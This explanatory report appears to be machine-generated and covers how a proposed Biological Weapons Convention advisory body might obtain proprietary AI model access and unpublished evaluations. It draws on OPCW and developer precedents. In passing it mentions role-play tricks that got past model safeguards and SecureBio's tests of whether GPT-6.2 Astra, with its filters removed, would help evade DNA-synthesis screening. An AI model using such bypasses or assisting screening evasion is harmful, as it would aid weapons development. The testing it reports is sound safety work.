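# How an international advisory body could get access to proprietary AI models and unpublished safety evaluations

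## The advisory body proposed for the Biological Weapons Convention and what it could ask for

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is a 1972 treaty under which nearly 190 states have promised never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons. It has no inspectors and no agreed procedure for checking whether members comply. Its permanent staff, the Implementation Support Unit in Geneva, has four posts. Since 2022, member states have been negotiating over a scientific advisory body, a group of experts who would report to them on new science and technology but would have no decision-making power.

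Such a body would have to assess artificial intelligence, among other subjects. Some AI models answer detailed questions about laboratory work, others design proteins or whole genomes, and experts disagree about how much any of this would help someone make a weapon. Companies hold much of the evidence. Developers run safety evaluations, which test what a model can do or is inclined to do, and publish some of the results in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model. They keep the remaining results and the model itself in-house.

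The advisory body would depend on what companies and governments chose to show it, because it would have no power to inspect a company or demand a document. They would decide what to share based partly on whether they trusted it to keep their secrets.

### A treaty without inspectors

In *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026), Richard Guthrie, who writes daily reports from BWC meetings, accepts that the treaty lacks an institutional structure and a formal system for verifying compliance. But he credits it with a major part in preventing the spread of biological weapons that commentators had feared. States tried to add verification through a binding protocol in the 1990s, but the talks halted in 2001.

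The next serious attempt came at the end of 2022, when the treaty's Ninth Review Conference, a meeting of its members held about every five years, set up a Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention. The group was given seven topics, ranging from verification to finance. It was also asked to recommend how to establish two permanent mechanisms, one to promote international cooperation in peaceful biology and the other to review science and technology and advise the member states. Diplomats treat the two as a pair, so a dispute about cooperation, such as one over export controls, can also delay the scientific advisory body. In August 2026 they were still reordering paragraphs so that the two texts would mirror each other, which CBW Events took as a sign of the political link between them.

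The Working Group decides by consensus, so a single delegation can block any sentence in the draft. CBW Events reported that most delegations broadly support the draft and that the objections in recent sessions have come from Iran and Russia. But on 18 August 2026, the United States was the only delegation that declined to join a consensus on wording about geographical representation and gender balance among the experts.

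The negotiators' draft is colour-coded. Green text has been agreed in a formal meeting, yellow text only in an informal one, and square brackets mark proposals still in dispute. When the ninth session closed on 21 August 2026, the chair, Ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, said 93.5 per cent of the text was green or yellow, according to the United Nations transcript. That figure somewhat overstates progress, because the chair had set aside some of the hardest questions, including where the new bodies must act by consensus, and even green text commits nobody until the states adopt the whole draft. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned the same meeting that the process "risks imploding" without an agreement.

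The Working Group's tenth and last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the delegates by video that AI risked dramatically increasing the threat from biological weapons, as Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reported. The states had not adopted the text when the session opened. Even if they did, the Working Group can only recommend the advisory body. The decision to create it belongs to the Tenth Review Conference, due in 2027. The annual Meeting of States Parties, scheduled for 14–16 December, was to set the conference dates.

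### Levels of access

Access to an AI model or its evaluations can mean very different things. Suppose a developer has concluded that its new model would give an untrained person little help in making a biological weapon, and the advisory body wants to know whether to believe that conclusion.

| Level of access | What the body would have | What it would still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing | A talk by company staff, with time for questions | Nearly everything, including which tests the staff left out |
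| Written report | A fixed text that it can cite, compare with later reports and show to other experts | The results behind the summary |
| Raw results | The test questions, the model's answers, the scores and the graders' notes | That the file is complete and that the company tried hard to get the best out of the model |
| Ordinary use | The model as a customer meets it, open to the body's own questions | What the model could do without its refusals and filters |
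| Use with safeguards removed | A version that answers requests the public version would refuse | That this version matches the released one in other respects |
| Weights | The numbers that make up the trained model, to run, alter and retrain on its own machines | Little about that model, but everything about models the company has not handed over |

The step from ordinary use to use without safeguards matters most for biology. A public model refuses many dangerous requests, and filters block others. A tester who gets a refusal learns something about the safeguards but very little about the model's underlying knowledge, which someone could reach by stealing the weights or finding a way past the refusals. To judge the model's capability, testers need a version that answers. That version is itself a hazard, so a developer has reason to give it to very few people.

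The kinds of access in the table are not strictly ranked by usefulness, because a committee can sometimes learn more from raw results than from using the model through a customer account. Some of the most informative evaluations are trials that compare people attempting a task with the model's help to people attempting it without. These trials take weeks or months and need many participants, so a committee could not repeat one from a customer account. It could, however, read the data in an afternoon and find out whether the groups were too small or the participants already knew the subject.

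A developer may withhold material for two separate reasons. The first is commercial confidentiality, which protects trade secrets from competitors. The weights of a leading model are among the most valuable trade secrets any company owns. The second is that the material is hazardous, meaning it could help someone do harm if it got out. A list of test questions about dangerous pathogens may have no commercial value, but a careful company would still be very reluctant to send it to an advisory body.

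### Models anyone can test

The body would not need permission to examine open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and test. Many biological design tools, which are models trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes and other molecules, are open-weight. The leading general-purpose models, from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are proprietary, which means that their owners keep the weights private and outsiders can use the models only on the owners' terms.

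The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released its genome model Evo 2 in 2025 with the weights, the code and the training data. As a precaution, the developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, and any competent laboratory can check how well that works. The division between open biological tools and closed general-purpose models has exceptions, though. Google DeepMind released the code of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and the molecules that bind to them, but gave the weights only to academic researchers who applied. Some general-purpose models are open-weight, which gives outsiders at least a lower bound on what the best closed models can do.

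As a result, the body could learn a good deal about design tools, whose users mostly have training in biology already, but much less about proprietary general models, the ones that might help people without that training through steps they could not manage alone. CBW Events recorded that Meyer opened the August session by pointing to recent reports of AI-designed viruses not previously seen in nature. An expert group could probably assess a result of that kind from the published paper and the released model. It could not determine whether a closed model could run the design tool for a beginner, because it would not have access to that model.

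### Where the evidence would come from

Four sources are open to a body that cannot compel anyone.

Developers can brief the advisory body and, in principle, grant any level of access in the table, since they own all the material involved. They also have the most obvious interest in what the body concludes. National AI institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are government bodies that test advanced models. They work by agreement with developers and may see a model before its public release, sometimes in versions with weaker safeguards, but their agreements do not necessarily allow them to share what they see.

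States also have classified assessments from intelligence services and defence laboratories. These may draw on information that no company has, such as who is trying to build a weapon. A government that shares an assessment will usually give its conclusion but withhold the evidence and reasoning behind it. With published research, anyone can criticise the methods and often the data too. But independent researchers can study only the models they have access to, which tend to be open models and versions of closed ones that have been on sale for some time.

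A body with all four could set one against another. Whether it gets beyond the published papers depends on its rules.

### The draft decision

The fullest public statement of those rules is the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which the group's chairperson submitted on 1 October. Its third annex is a draft decision to establish a "Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism", with terms of reference and regulations attached. Negotiators have since moved, reworded and cut parts of the October text, so it indicates what the states had in mind but not the final wording.

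The mechanism would have two standing bodies. Every member state could nominate one expert to the Review Group, which would meet for four days a year and write a broad review of its assigned topics. A Reporting Committee of up to 25 members would then discuss the same topics at two three-day meetings and write findings and recommendations. Both bodies would work by consensus, and their reports could include minority views. For a narrow technical question, the states could add a temporary working group of up to 15 people, including experts from outside the two standing bodies. The Implementation Support Unit would get three new posts to support this work.

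States would first have to put AI on the agenda. In the October draft, the Review Conference chooses the broad themes by consensus, and the annual Meeting of States Parties may assign specific topics within them. On 21 August 2026, delegates agreed on a newer version, in which the Review Group discusses the topics that the Review Conference assigns and any others that the states approve, according to the United Nations transcript of the morning meeting. Topics will compete for ten days of meetings a year. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026), a commentary for the UN's disarmament research institute, puts threats to agriculture and materiel alongside AI-enabled ones and argues that measures under the treaty must cover the full range.

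The body's functions in the October draft are to monitor, assess and report on scientific developments, and to advise. By August 2026 the wording added that the experts would "identify" and "prioritize" developments, and would report to the states "upon their request", according to the United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*. That source is an automatic transcript, not an official record. Experts do all of these things with information they already have, and the draft does not give them the function of obtaining information from anyone unwilling to share it.

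The BWC Working Group's draft also does not require anyone to give the advisory body information. Elsewhere in the draft, the language on sharing is all voluntary, with states "encouraged" to exchange reflections on the risks and opportunities of new technology and "invited" to submit papers on their national approaches. Treaties in any case bind states, not companies. A developer would have to answer the advisory body only if its own government passed a law requiring it to, and the draft does not call for such laws.

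Disclosure might become mandatory later. The same draft proposes a new working group on compliance and verification, which could consider mandatory declarations and on-site checks, though under its mandate any investigative measures should balance effective verification against national security information and "confidential proprietary rights". The group would report to the Eleventh Review Conference, which CBW Events expects in 2032, so an advisory body founded in 2027 would have to rely on voluntary disclosure for at least its first five years.

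The advisory body could still ask, and the draft offers it some ways to do so. The most useful is a provision on temporary working groups, which lets a group's chairperson invite experts from universities, industry and other organisations to join and contribute to its meetings. A developer's biosecurity staff or an official from a national AI institute could use this provision to give a briefing and provide a written report or a file of raw results.

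The draft doesn't mention computers, testing staff or secure premises, and a committee that meets for six days a year could not run a serious evaluation of a model even if a company gave it an account with every safeguard off. The realistic option would be for a temporary group to ask a laboratory or institute to run tests for it. The BWC Working Group's text allows states to fund such a group through voluntary contributions. A government could offer its own institute's time, but the body would then be relying on that government's institute.

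The chairperson proposes a temporary group, which is created through a "written silence procedure", in which a proposal passes if no state objects by a deadline. A second silence procedure confirms the members. One state could therefore block a working group on AI, and the states best placed to object include those where the developers have their headquarters. CBW Events reported that by 20 August 2026 delegates had agreed that the groups may exist "for a specific time".

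Some members might also have inside knowledge. The Reporting Committee is to consist of eminent persons from research institutions, universities, "biological industry companies, and defence and military organisations". The list does not include AI companies, though a drug company with its own design tools would fit. A defence scientist on the committee might well have read a classified assessment of AI and biology but could not show it to the other 24 members. If that scientist argued a point with unusual confidence, the others could not tell whether secret evidence supported it.

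Delegates also disagreed about when the committee's reports should be considered. Russia and Cuba wanted the Review Conference to consider them, and Russia cited the treaty's Article XII, which places the review of new science there. The United Kingdom's delegate replied on 18 August, according to the United Nations transcript, that saving up five annual reports for one conference would seriously undermine the advice. Such a delay would make advice about AI nearly worthless, since a developer may replace a model several times within a year. On 19 August, delegates agreed that the Review Group would report to the states annually and that the Review Conference would receive a five-year compilation.

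### What the body could promise to keep secret

A developer deciding whether to hand over unpublished results would first check the confidentiality rule. In the BWC Working Group's October 2025 draft, this is Rule 8 of the regulations, a single sentence saying that deliberations "will take place in closed sessions".

Closed sessions exclude journalists and lobbyists, but any member state can attend those of the Review Group. Each state may have an expert there, and a state without one may send an observer on seven days' notice. A company that briefed the Review Group could therefore be briefing rivals of its own government. It would be safer speaking to the Reporting Committee or a temporary group, which are smaller and admit observers only with the chairperson's written approval.

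Under the terms of reference, experts should also be required to disclose conflicts of interest and give "assurances of confidentiality, as appropriate". The draft does not specify what an assurance would cover, how long it would last or who decides when one is appropriate. The code of conduct forbids members to use what they learn "for purposes contrary to the Convention", which means for biological weapons. A member who passed a developer's test results to a competing developer would not break that clause, but might break the general duty to act in good faith. The chairperson and vice-chairpersons may suspend or dismiss a member for breaking the code of conduct, but the draft sets no such penalty for breaking the rule on closed sessions.

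The draft also lacks much else that a company's lawyer would look for. It has no rules for marking, storing, copying or returning confidential documents, and it doesn't treat hazardous information separately. It makes no provision for a confidential annex to a report, and the Implementation Support Unit may post the body's findings online. Reports also include minority views, so a dissenting expert whose reasons relied on a company's private data would have to either cite the data or leave the reasons out.

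Under rules like these, a cautious developer would probably offer a briefing rather than share its documents. A briefing leaves no file behind, and the company can decide on the day how much to disclose. But the experts would learn less from a briefing than from any other level of access. The states could address this without any new power over companies by writing stricter rules for their own experts.

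### The dispute over conflicts of interest

A company would also want to know who was reading its material, because a committee member might work for a competitor or a foreign defence ministry. Under the BWC Working Group's October 2025 draft, a member would tell the chairperson about any conflict of interest. The chairperson would tell the other members and could then ask the member with the conflict to stay out of the matter.

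By August 2026 delegates were debating a pared-down text. Its paragraph 39 would have each member of the Reporting Committee and of any temporary group submit a statement of conflicts of interest to the Implementation Support Unit if any activity could affect their impartiality or the appearance of it. According to the United Nations transcript, Germany's delegate told the 18 August meeting that earlier versions had addressed the consequences and that negotiators had deleted that language.

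Russia wanted the paragraph removed. Its delegate argued that the government appointing an expert is responsible for considering conflicts of interest beforehand, that Russia has no practice of making these statements, and that groundless accusations of conflict could be used to block the experts' work. Meyer, the chair, repeatedly raised the problem of enforcement. If an expert hid shares in a big biological company, he asked, would the states punish the expert or the country that sent the expert? "There is no teeth in this," he said. Cuba's delegate agreed that nobody could verify the statements.

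France defended the paragraph as a guard against politics, because the body was meant to have scientists talk to one another, not repeat the national positions already heard in the room. It proposed that experts submit the declaration before their appointment, so that a government could reconsider its choice. Canada's delegate, a scientist by training, explained that such declarations are routine in science, mostly mandatory, and not a punishment, since a paper can be published even with a glaring conflict stated at the end. The American delegate added that the states want people with experience, and that a candidate without any conflict may have less to contribute. The delegate therefore thought it sensible to know where the advisers come from and read their advice with that in mind.

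India proposed a compromise in which states would encourage experts to make a statement voluntarily and in good faith, and nobody could hold a missing statement against them. Panama objected that a voluntary declaration could undermine the mechanism. Panama's position is stronger, because if the statement is optional, a reader cannot tell whether an expert who leaves it out has no conflict of interest or prefers not to mention one.

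The American point is especially strong for AI. Few people have seen unpublished evaluations of leading models, and most of them work or have worked for a developer, for a contractor that ran the tests, or for a government. A rule that excluded them all would leave the committee without informed members. If they join without declaring their interests, the other members cannot discount what they hear, and a company cannot find out whether its rival is in the room. Meyer was right that the paragraph contains no penalty, but a declaration mostly serves its purpose without one, because it is mainly useful to the people who read it.

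Russia's fear of groundless accusations is harder to dismiss in a body that works by consensus, because anyone who wanted to stall an unwelcome report could easily do so by challenging the one member who had worked for an AI company. The United Kingdom suggested that the chair of the body concerned could review the membership of anyone who filed an incomplete or inaccurate statement, which would at least make one person responsible for the question. Meyer asked for volunteers to find new wording, and CBW Events recorded the matter as unresolved.

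Both sides cited the chemical weapons treaty as a precedent. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty and can carry out inspections, has had a Scientific Advisory Board for many years. India's delegate said that conflict-of-interest questions may have become political under that treaty. Poland's delegate, speaking from experience of the OPCW, replied that the board's rules are stricter than anything in paragraph 39, since they invite members to report one another's conflicts. The delegate added that, to their knowledge, no state had abused the rules.

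## How the chemical weapons treaty's science advisers assessed AI in 2025

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board has already tried to do for chemistry much of what the BWC's advisers would have to do for biology. In 2025 a temporary working group under the board spent a year studying how AI affects the Chemical Weapons Convention, and reported in March 2026. The OPCW's inspectors check chemicals, weapons and factories. The group had no right to examine an AI model or demand a company's test results, so it relied on its own members, invited speakers and published research.

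The group was easier to set up than a BWC one would be. The OPCW's Director-General created it and appointed its chair, whereas under the BWC draft a single state's objection could block a working group. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the group's final report, lists 15 members from 14 states and a mandate from 1 January to 31 December 2025. The full group met for three days at a time, twice in the Netherlands and once in Shanghai. Members also held regular video calls, and some of them gathered in December to draft the report. The full meetings gave the group nine days on AI alone, while the BWC body would have ten days a year for all its topics.

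### Who informed the group

Eight of the members worked at universities, two at military institutions and one at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute linked to the Chinese government. The other four came from industry. Michael Kuiper worked for Google DeepMind, Arthur Li for Chemical.AI, which makes software that plans how to synthesise a molecule, and Molly Strausbaugh for CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society that compiles chemical data. The chair, Catharina Müller-Buschbaum, worked for the consulting firm Accenture.

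The group heard 26 presentations: three from OPCW staff, ten from members and 13 from invited experts. The list of invited speakers has 14 names, probably because one speaker shared a talk with a member. Six of the 14 worked for companies: Google DeepMind, IBM, NVIDIA, Chemical.AI, the Polish synthesis-software firm molecule.one and a drug manufacturer. Another six came from universities, one from an Italian non-profit that develops emergency training and one from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Nobody on the list worked for a national AI institute, and Google DeepMind was the only developer of leading general-purpose models to send a speaker. These gaps matter because the members called the speakers' perspectives "the primary foundation for the recommendations" in their acknowledgements.

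Members helped to find the speakers. The board's secretary encouraged them to suggest names at the opening session in April 2025, according to the OPCW's *Summary of the First Meeting* (2025). At least five of the 14 invited speakers had a visible link to a member's employer. The speakers from Google DeepMind, Chemical.AI and Cadi Ayyad University in Morocco each had a colleague in the group. A fourth had written a thesis with the Austrian military centre where a member worked, and the fifth speaker's company, molecule.one, had launched its software in partnership with CAS, a member's employer. None of this is improper, since a group that cannot compel anyone will naturally turn to people it knows, but such a group will also tend to miss institutions where it has no contacts.

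In April, Joana Iljazi of Google DeepMind gave the briefing closest to what the BWC's advisers would need. It covered "thinking models", general-purpose models trained to reason through a problem in steps, and how the company handles dangerous capabilities. Staff work out how someone might misuse a model, partly by attacking it themselves, then test the model against limits they have set, and then add protections such as filtering the training data. On chemical weapons, Iljazi presented guiding questions for defining the risk and deciding what level of capability would be worrying.

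Several members were concerned that models could help someone make or buy chemical weapons. The group discussed tricks, such as role play, that had got past models' safeguards. Iljazi and others said that recent models resisted these tricks better but that gaps remained. The group also discussed whether current evaluations were good enough to identify new threats.

The OPCW's public summary of the talk includes test results only from general benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, on which the models had passed expert level. It gives no results from chemical misuse evaluations. Iljazi may have presented some, but the group's final report cites none. The members therefore learned how one developer organises its safety work, but had to take its findings on trust. The group published its report 11 months after the talk, although Iljazi had told members that meaningful improvements were arriving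 within weeks.

### The evidence on misuse

The group discussed misuse in two passages of its final report, one on synthesis software and automated laboratories and the other on software that predicts a chemical's properties. The footnotes to those passages cite only public sources. No finding in either passage is based on a developer's unpublished evaluation or on a test that the group ran itself.

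The group's best-known source is a 2022 paper by Fabio Urbina and colleagues, who altered a commercial drug-discovery model so that it generated tens of thousands of molecules it predicted to be highly toxic. The paper is good evidence that someone can use a helpful design tool for harm, but much weaker evidence that they could make the molecules, because the toxicity was only predicted and a design still has to be synthesised. The group also drew on a RAND paper that identified 15 organisations offering "cloud labs", where customers send instructions over the internet and robots do the experiments. It relied partly on draft guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for signs of misuse. That guidance contains advice to developers, not results from the institute's tests.

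The group's most worrying claim was that public prediction tools make it increasingly feasible for people with limited training in chemistry to identify new toxic chemicals. The claim has no footnote. It may well be true, but showing that would take a controlled trial with beginners, and the group cited none.

The meeting summaries contain more direct evidence than the final report, and some of it is reassuring. In April the subgroup on synthesis called planning chemical routes with software a largely solved problem. The OPCW's *Summary of the Second Meeting* (2025) reports that by June the same subgroup had reviewed several publicly available tools and found that they usually point to routes already in the scientific literature. Judging whether a new route would work still took deep expertise. The speaker from molecule.one made a similar point in April, estimating that 30 to 50 per cent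 of chemical reactions fail.

At the Shanghai meeting in June, Ning Xia of Chemical.AI showed that the company's own software could propose routes to known chemical weapons within 30 seconds. The company volunteered an unflattering fact about its product, which is a reason to include industry in such meetings. But the demonstration also showed how capable the product is, and the OPCW's summary does not mention any laboratory check of the proposed routes.

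The nearest thing to an independent test was a master's thesis from the Vienna University of Technology, which Mariella Steinöcker presented in September. Steinöcker studied whether people outside any government could use AI and a simple laboratory to make chemical weapons. According to the OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025), Steinöcker compared six synthesis-planning tools, including IBM's and Chemical.AI's, on two precursors of chemical weapons. Four of the proposed routes were then tried in the laboratory. Some produced the intended chemical, while others failed because the results could not be reproduced, the technical standard was low or the software's suggestion was wrong.

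Four routes are too few to estimate a failure rate, and precursors are not weapons. But the thesis compared competing companies' products on the same task and checked some of the answers in the laboratory. No one else who briefed the group is recorded as having done this when studying misuse. The subgroup on synthesis noted the thesis's relevance. That same month, the subgroup judged that making and handling toxic chemicals in automated laboratories still required substantial expertise, which limited the immediate risk of misuse.

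The final report's passages on misuse include neither the thesis nor that judgement. People who read only the report therefore see a warning supported by published papers, but not the most direct evidence of how often the software fails. The group had access to that evidence but did not use it.

The group had enough information to establish that synthesis-planning software is widely available, that some vendors do not check who their users are, and that remote laboratories may weaken the signs monitoring has relied on, such as purchases of chemicals and equipment. It could not establish how much a leading general-purpose model would help a beginner, how well that model's safeguards work, or whether a new release is more dangerous than the previous one.

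The group's instructions partly explain this. The Director-General asked it to cover six technical areas, including synthesis planning, combining data from sensors, and simulation for training. Misuse fell under broader questions, such as which red flags might reveal it. The published summaries do not mention the group asking any developer for unpublished results, so the OPCW's experience is little evidence of whether companies would refuse a BWC body that did ask.

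The group's members did have ordinary access to a leading proprietary model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they used to combine their contributions and draft text. In the annex explaining this, they describe it as an assistant for writing and analysis and don't mention testing it for misuse.

### What the group recommended

Ten of the 16 recommendations in the OPCW's report concern the organisation's own tools, staff and training, or help for member states. The other six deal with monitoring AI and engaging the people who build it.

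The group recommended that, after its own mandate ended, the OPCW keep monitoring AI through staff assessments, expert meetings, smaller groups drawn from the Scientific Advisory Board, or a combination of these. For automated laboratories it recommended further steps, including "systematic engagement" with leading developers, periodic technical assessments and exercises based on real uses. It also advised the OPCW to build the in-house ability to judge such systems and, separately, to hire data scientists and software engineers. A BWC body would find this hard to copy because its secretariat is small.

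The group proposed that OPCW staff keep a current list of vendors of synthesis-planning software, paying special attention to platforms that anyone can use without verification. Staff would try to make those vendors aware of the risks. The group also recommended partnerships with AI developers, chemists and scientific journals, and closer ties with outside organisations, which could include those working on AI safety.

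In most of this engagement, the OPCW would give information to the companies. The partnerships, for example, are meant to give developers "a greater awareness" of the treaty and of the risks. The group did not recommend asking developers for evaluation results, access to models before release, or versions without safeguards. A vendor list is useful and needs nobody's permission, but it would show only which products exist and how easily people can get them, not how dangerous they are.

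The recommendation on signs of misuse has a related weakness. The group wanted a list of indicators to help national authorities recognise misuse, and its suggestions include unusual patterns of queries on synthesis platforms and the use of anonymous connections for sensitive requests. The company running the platform is best placed to see these signs, and the authorities could not check for them without an arrangement for companies to report them. The group suggested drawing up the list in workshops with experts from member states, but these would not solve the problem unless the companies took part.

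The group acknowledged that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, which may explain its modest requests. But asking a company to share information voluntarily does not require such a mandate, so the group could have asked for more.

### A rehearsal for the BWC in Trieste

A year before the OPCW group began, scientists simulated a BWC advisory body's work on the same subject. The US National Academies and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of more than 150 academies of science, engineering and medicine, held the simulated meeting in Trieste, Italy, on 27 and 28 February 2024. They invited 38 participants from 32 countries and 20 online observers, and published the results in the InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention*. The exercise followed the two-stage design that states were considering, with a virtual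 meeting in November 2023 standing in for the larger, open group.

Three academics briefed the participants in Trieste. One described the BWC and the questions AI raises for it, another discussed using AI to control pests and diseases in South Africa, and the third, Nicole Wheeler of the University of Birmingham, presented a published report on governing AI in biology. The participants then split into two groups and listed ways AI could help or harm biotechnology, international cooperation and security, but by design they made no recommendations.

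The participants in the exercise considered protein design immediately relevant to the BWC and noted that nobody had reported a concrete attempt to develop a biological weapon with AI. They also wanted a temporary working group of virologists, microbiologists, biochemists and experts on AI models, much like the format the OPCW used the following year. The organisers judged that the exercise had successfully simulated how an advisory body would be convened and deliberate. That is fair, but a real body would also have to obtain evidence that its owners had not published, which the exercise did not rehearse.

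One of the participants' technical judgements was soon out of date. In 2024 they said one limit of biological design tools was that protein design did not scale up to more complex systems such as viruses. In August 2026 the chair of the BWC negotiations opened a session with reports of AI-designed viruses. Outsiders can notice such a change when the research is published, but if the evidence is in an unpublished evaluation, an advisory body might never learn that its conclusion is out of date.

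The participants also touched on access, and thought an advisory body could engage with AI companies and report on current capabilities. The InterAcademy Partnership recorded arguments for making data open, so that others can check whether they are suitable for a model, and for protecting sensitive information. The participants did not suggest how an advisory body might see protected material without releasing it.

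The OPCW group went further than the Trieste meeting in almost every respect. It had a year, heard from companies and agreed on specific recommendations. But it was not much better placed to judge how dangerous a proprietary model might be, because it had still not obtained any unpublished test results.

### Employees of AI companies as members

The OPCW group let AI company employees serve as members, not just testify. Kuiper, the Google DeepMind employee, led the subgroup on synthesis and automation, which produced much of the final report's discussion of misuse. Li's employer sells the kind of software that the group wanted the OPCW to list and monitor. The group agreed on its findings by consensus, and I know of no sign that Kuiper or Li skewed them.

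 The group listed the members' employers in its report but did not publish statements of their interests.

The case for such members is that they know things outsiders cannot learn from publications. An employee may know which evaluations a company runs, which ones its staff distrust and how a model behaves before safeguards are added. A member who attends for a year can also correct colleagues' mistakes as they arise, unlike a one-hour speaker. Having a member from Google DeepMind may also have helped the group get the company's safety briefing.

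But employees must still keep their employers' secrets, and Kuiper's seat on the group brought in expertise without Google DeepMind's unpublished evidence. In Shanghai, Kuiper gave the group an overview of the main language models. The OPCW's summary covers the models' different strengths, public leaderboards for comparing them and the need to double-check their answers. The talk was useful to chemists, but a well-informed outsider could have said the same.

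Having one company's employee as a member can also discourage other companies from sharing. To show the group unpublished results, OpenAI or Anthropic would have had to show them to an employee of a direct competitor. Declaring the conflict of interest would not solve this unless the member also left the room and had no access to the documents.

Letting employees lead the work on their own industry carries a subtler risk. Even honest employees may find a request for raw results unreasonable, or see awareness-raising as the natural way to deal with companies. The OPCW group's recommendations lean toward awareness-raising, though its limited mandate and diplomatic habits could explain this equally well.

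A BWC working group on AI would probably gain more than it risked by including industry members, if someone without a stake in the products led the drafting on misuse and members did not see rivals' confidential material. The group would also need people who have tested models for a government or an independent laboratory, because they could identify the questions a company's briefing had left unanswered. The OPCW group had nobody from a national AI institute among its members or invited speakers to do this.

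## What AI developers show to outsiders, and on what terms

In 2025 the OPCW's advisers received only a briefing from one developer of leading general-purpose models. During 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI let a few outsiders see far more, including models with their safeguards removed and the private version of a published report. They did so under agreements with organisations the developers chose. Most of these agreements don't cover biology, but they are the best guide to what a developer might accept from a BWC body.

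### A system card and an outside test

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged the model against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2, which concerns new weapons, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of extremely specialised experts. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and expressed some uncertainty about CB-2.

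The CB-1 judgement bears on whether a model helps people without much training, which is what the BWC's advisers would most want to know. According to MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed this part of the card, Anthropic "treats" several Claude models as having that ability. An advisory body would need the results behind the judgement to tell whether tests showed that the models have the ability or Anthropic could not rule it out.

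For CB-2, Anthropic ran several tests, some automated and some involving people. MCNAIR noted that, to its knowledge, the newest automated test was a task in designing RNA sequences, which Anthropic had introduced in May with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. An old test can still be useful, but it stops being informative once models do well on it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also listed an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. Anyone comparing verdicts from before and after that change would have to check that they concern the same question.

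SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's release on 17 November 2026 and published the results in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions built on the same underlying model. Some had the full safeguards of the public product. Another lacked the classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous exchanges, and a "railfree" version had neither the classifiers nor the refusals OpenAI had trained into the model.

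| Test | What it measures | Result in SecureBio's public summary |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Answers to hard questions about virology | About 61%, against 21.6% for human experts |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Answers to hard questions about human pathogens | A modest improvement on GPT-6 Astra, without a figure |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and World-Class Biology | Molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge | Lower than GPT-6 Astra, without figures |
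| ReproBAIT | Whether the model can rebuild a published biological AI tool from the scientific papers | 77.9% to 106.6%, depending on the task |
| Advanced Screening Evasion | Whether the model can get past the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on orders | 69.8%, against 72.8% for GPT-6 Astra |

SecureBio put the remaining benchmark figures in a longer technical report and concluded that the model was highly capable but not a distinct step up from its predecessors in biology. The knowledge test scores leave out questions the model refused to answer, so they measure its knowledge rather than what a customer could get from it. None of the tests compared people working with and without the model. SecureBio's results are therefore good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra has more knowledge of virology than most virologists can recall under test conditions, but only indirect evidence that it would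 help a beginner in a laboratory.

The most useful finding was that, with the classifiers off, an early version of the model refused only 2.1 per cent of the requests in the screening-evasion test. Earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, but SecureBio argued that refusals trained into the model still matter because users can sometimes get round the classifiers and OpenAI may switch them off for trusted customers.

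SecureBio got access on 26 October, reported preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio chose its own methods. The public summary appeared on 2 December, about two weeks after the release. An advisory body whose committees meet ten days a year could not work to this schedule, but it could easily read the results afterwards.

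The advisory body would also have to watch for changes after launch. SecureBio has a separate set of 542 prompts, called BioTIER, ranging from the most dangerous topics to ordinary biology. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (SecureBio, 2026) shows results for models from ten developers over the month to 5 November. Most scores stayed flat, but one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts rose from about 37 to 57 per cent in early November. A system card written at launch could not have shown that change. Developers do amend their cards, and OpenAI (2026) logged at least two changes to the GPT-6 Astra card in September, so an advisory body would need to record which version it had read.

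### Standards for reporting

Few studies have checked how completely developers describe their biological tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. Each report included useful details that the others left out, but all three were weak on examples of test material and on testing conditions.

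Those conditions include the prompts, the tools and the number of attempts. They matter because a low score may mean the model is weak or the testers didn't try hard. The three reports were also among the most detailed available, so the typical report was probably worse. The comparison covers benchmarks, so a developer could do well on it while saying little about trials with human participants.

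Outside evaluators also have a standard, the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, which they can use to document the conditions they worked under. SecureBio reviewed its assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra against AEF-1. A BWC body could borrow from both standards without asking any company for confidential information. It could put the same list of questions to every developer, publish the list, and record which questions each one declined to answer.

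### Why developers withhold material

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to the company's safety work. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Developers also have reasons they are less likely to state. Showing the material in private would address some of these reasons much better than others.

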